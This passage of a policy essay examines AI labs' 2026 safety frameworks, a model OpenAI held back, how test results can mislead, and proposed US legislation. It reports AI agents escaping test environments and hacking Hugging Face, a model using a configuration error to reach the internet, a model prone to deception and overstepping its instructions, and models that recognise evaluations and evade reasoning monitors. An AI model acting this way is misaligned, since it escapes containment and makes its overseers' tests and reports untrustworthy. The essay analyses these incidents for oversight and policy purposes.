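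OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with comparable dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning is that a strict safeguard prevents little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This is sometimes true, but less often than it sounds, because the rival's model may be harder to use or its maker may fix it the following week. If every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one effectively sets the standard, since the others only have to be slightly more careful. The duty to announce a change is the most useful condition, because it at least lets outsiders see when the company has used the clause.

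Anthropic went further when it released version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. *Time* reported that the old policy had barred the company from training models above a certain level unless adequate protections were in place. It said that under the new policy, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. If two companies made the same promise to delay and each believed the other was ahead, neither would have to do so.

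In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports with external review. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. This is a fair defence, since a promise everybody expects the company to break won't make anyone hurry. But the old rule was easy to check. An outsider could ask whether the protections existed before the model did, whereas now they have to judge whether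 a long report is convincing.

Cost is the relevant condition of the three that the withdrawal prediction requires, because a developer that waits alone loses customers and staff to competitors that go ahead.

OpenAI then began to advocate for the rule's return. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced training runs. OpenAI later proposed shared thresholds, at each of which a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going on. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), its reason was that a company holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal did not set the exact thresholds.

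That proposal is close to Anthropic's original idea, except that it would also bind competitors. It supports the prediction that a withdrawn control returns if the need persists, though so far the control has returned only as a proposal. It also suggests that in February Anthropic gave up on acting alone more than it gave up on the principle.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company paused much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios'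 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay could have been expensive.

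The delay was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the August 7 announcement, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By then the company monitored the model's full activity, including its written reasoning, and had introduced an alignment test, which examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that failed the test could be blocked even from internal use. These controls permitted a launch, consistent with the first prediction. That is not a problem if the controls work, since customers and the public would want protections that make a useful product safe enough to sell. The value of an alignment test depends on what the company does when a model fails it.

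On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but also more prone to deception and to going beyond what it was supposed to do.

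No law or court forced this decision, and OpenAI gave up an autumn launch. At the time, it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, because its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI maintained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence when it does proceed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the resulting system, in which a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release.

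A sceptic can still attribute the decision to motives other than safety. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions annoys paying customers, so OpenAI might have held it back simply because of its quality. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra and could fall back on it. OpenAI's agents were also in the news for breaking into other people's systems, and executives of AI companies were due at the White House the next day. About seven weeks later, OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

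None of this makes the decision insincere, but it does mean that the harder case has yet to come, in which a model works perfectly for its customers, endangers only other people, and its developer has a competitor close behind. The closest case so far is the original Astra in August, which had hacking abilities. OpenAI added protections and released it.

The public learns about failed models mainly when a company or newspaper reveals them. Outsiders can't tell how many other models barely passed, or whether OpenAI lowered the pass mark for any of them. Jackson gives the company credit but argues that a private business shouldn't decide whether to release its own potentially dangerous product.

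### When a good score misleads

All of this assumes that the tests show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Unlike a voice clone, which cannot detect whether it is reaching a bank or a laboratory, an AI model may be able to recognise a test, and it may behave better when it does.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks of some kind, but in only 0.5% of the tests that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *r* of them, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then

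measured misbehaviour = *r* × 0.5% + (1 − *r*) × 5%

With *r* at 80%, the developer measures 1.4%. If the next version recognises 95% of the tests, the figure falls to about 0.7%. The new model looks twice as safe, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are hard to interpret for this reason. In November 2026 the company reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, OpenAI's published report on its safety tests, quotes a finding that the model also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. The improvement may be real, or it may come partly from the model being better at recognizing simulations. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Release tests and monitors are meant to be separate safeguards,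 but they protect less than they appear to if the same ability in the model weakens both.

OpenAI published these findings itself, and few banks have been as frank about their voice checks.

Training can also improve a test score without improving much else. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways to see which lessons carried over to new situations. A model trained directly on cases like those in a test did better on that test but not on separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, which was rather different from the training. Good behaviour can therefore carry over, but a developer can't find out whether it has by repeating the test it trained for.

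Seven months later, Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account when writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings are reasons to keep some tests away from the people who do the training.

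### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank that buys its voice check from a company like Nuance can't see how well it works. An AI developer builds the model, designs the tests, sets the pass mark and sells the product, so it knows far more than a bank does. It can also run a million tests where a bank would struggle to arrange thirty. But a bank can switch suppliers if it distrusts one, while a developer that tests its own model has nobody to challenge its results unless it gives outsiders access.

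On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement covers conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It may work well, but it depends on OpenAI continuing to invite the assessors.

The harm also differs from that of bank fraud. If an impostor empties an account, the bank can refund the customer and use its total losses to estimate roughly how bad its check is. Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test, and worse accidents might be impossible to reverse. A developer can't learn the rate of rare disasters by waiting for them, so a clean record is even weaker evidence here than it was for the banks. A control with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing catastrophically on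 any given day would still get through a year without a failure about 69% of the time.

Release tests also come too late for some risks. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI has responded to these earlier risks with reviews between stages and a system that, according to the company, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

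AI developers' main advantage is speed. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update in days, while Michigan took two years to start checking its fraud findings. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, but it can't change copies that other people have downloaded. Fast updates also make test results go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about eleven weeks of each other, so an assessor who needed three months would be describing a model the company had already replaced.

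### Three bills in Congress

If withdrawal requires law, liability or cost, then changing the law should change what developers do. It has already changed at least what they publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, its agents had escaped testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

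Pressure for federal rules grew during the autumn. In a letter to Senate leaders dated September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits (published by ARI, 2026). On November 19, three members of the House released an outline of a bipartisan bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

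| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve advanced models first | Government can block dangerous models |
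| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for unintended actions that harm third parties |

None of the three bills is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte, its Republican co-leader, has not formally signed on to the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

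Liability would change the developer's financial incentive to release early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seven-week delay costs a company $700 million in sales, and that releasing the model without waiting adds a 2% chance of $100 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $2 billion, so waiting is better for society as a whole. But the company gains from releasing immediately unless it expects to pay more than 35% of the damage. A liability rule can raise the share it expects to pay if victims can trace the harm to the model and the company has enough money to compensate them. Neither is certain after a very large disaster, and a bankrupt developer can pay only what it has left.

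Approval before release doesn't depend on anyone collecting damages afterwards, so it is better suited to irreversible harm. But the regulator needs a test that works. Thailand's and Vietnam's rules on face scans kept the scans in use after criminals had started collecting videos of people's faces. A licensing law could likewise keep an official test in use after models had learned to recognise it. Regulators also err on the side of caution, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would rarely notice a useful product that arrived a year late.

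Who tests a model may matter as much as who approves it. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations for testing. If developers could choose and pay their own examiners, they would have the same reason to prefer lenient ones that vendors of security products had. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government evaluators, who would test models before companies used them internally and again before public release. The government would have to compete with the companies it was inspecting to hire enough skilled evaluators.

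The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, a federal body for AI standards, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. This would address the problem that led Anthropic to loosen its policy, because a limit on every American developer would not make any of them fall behind domestic competitors. The limit would not bind developers in other countries.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. If OpenAI kept releasing a major Astra model every eleven weeks, it would release about seven more in those 18 months. The White House has moved faster on a narrower measure. Its SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so for now the companies will choose their own auditors.
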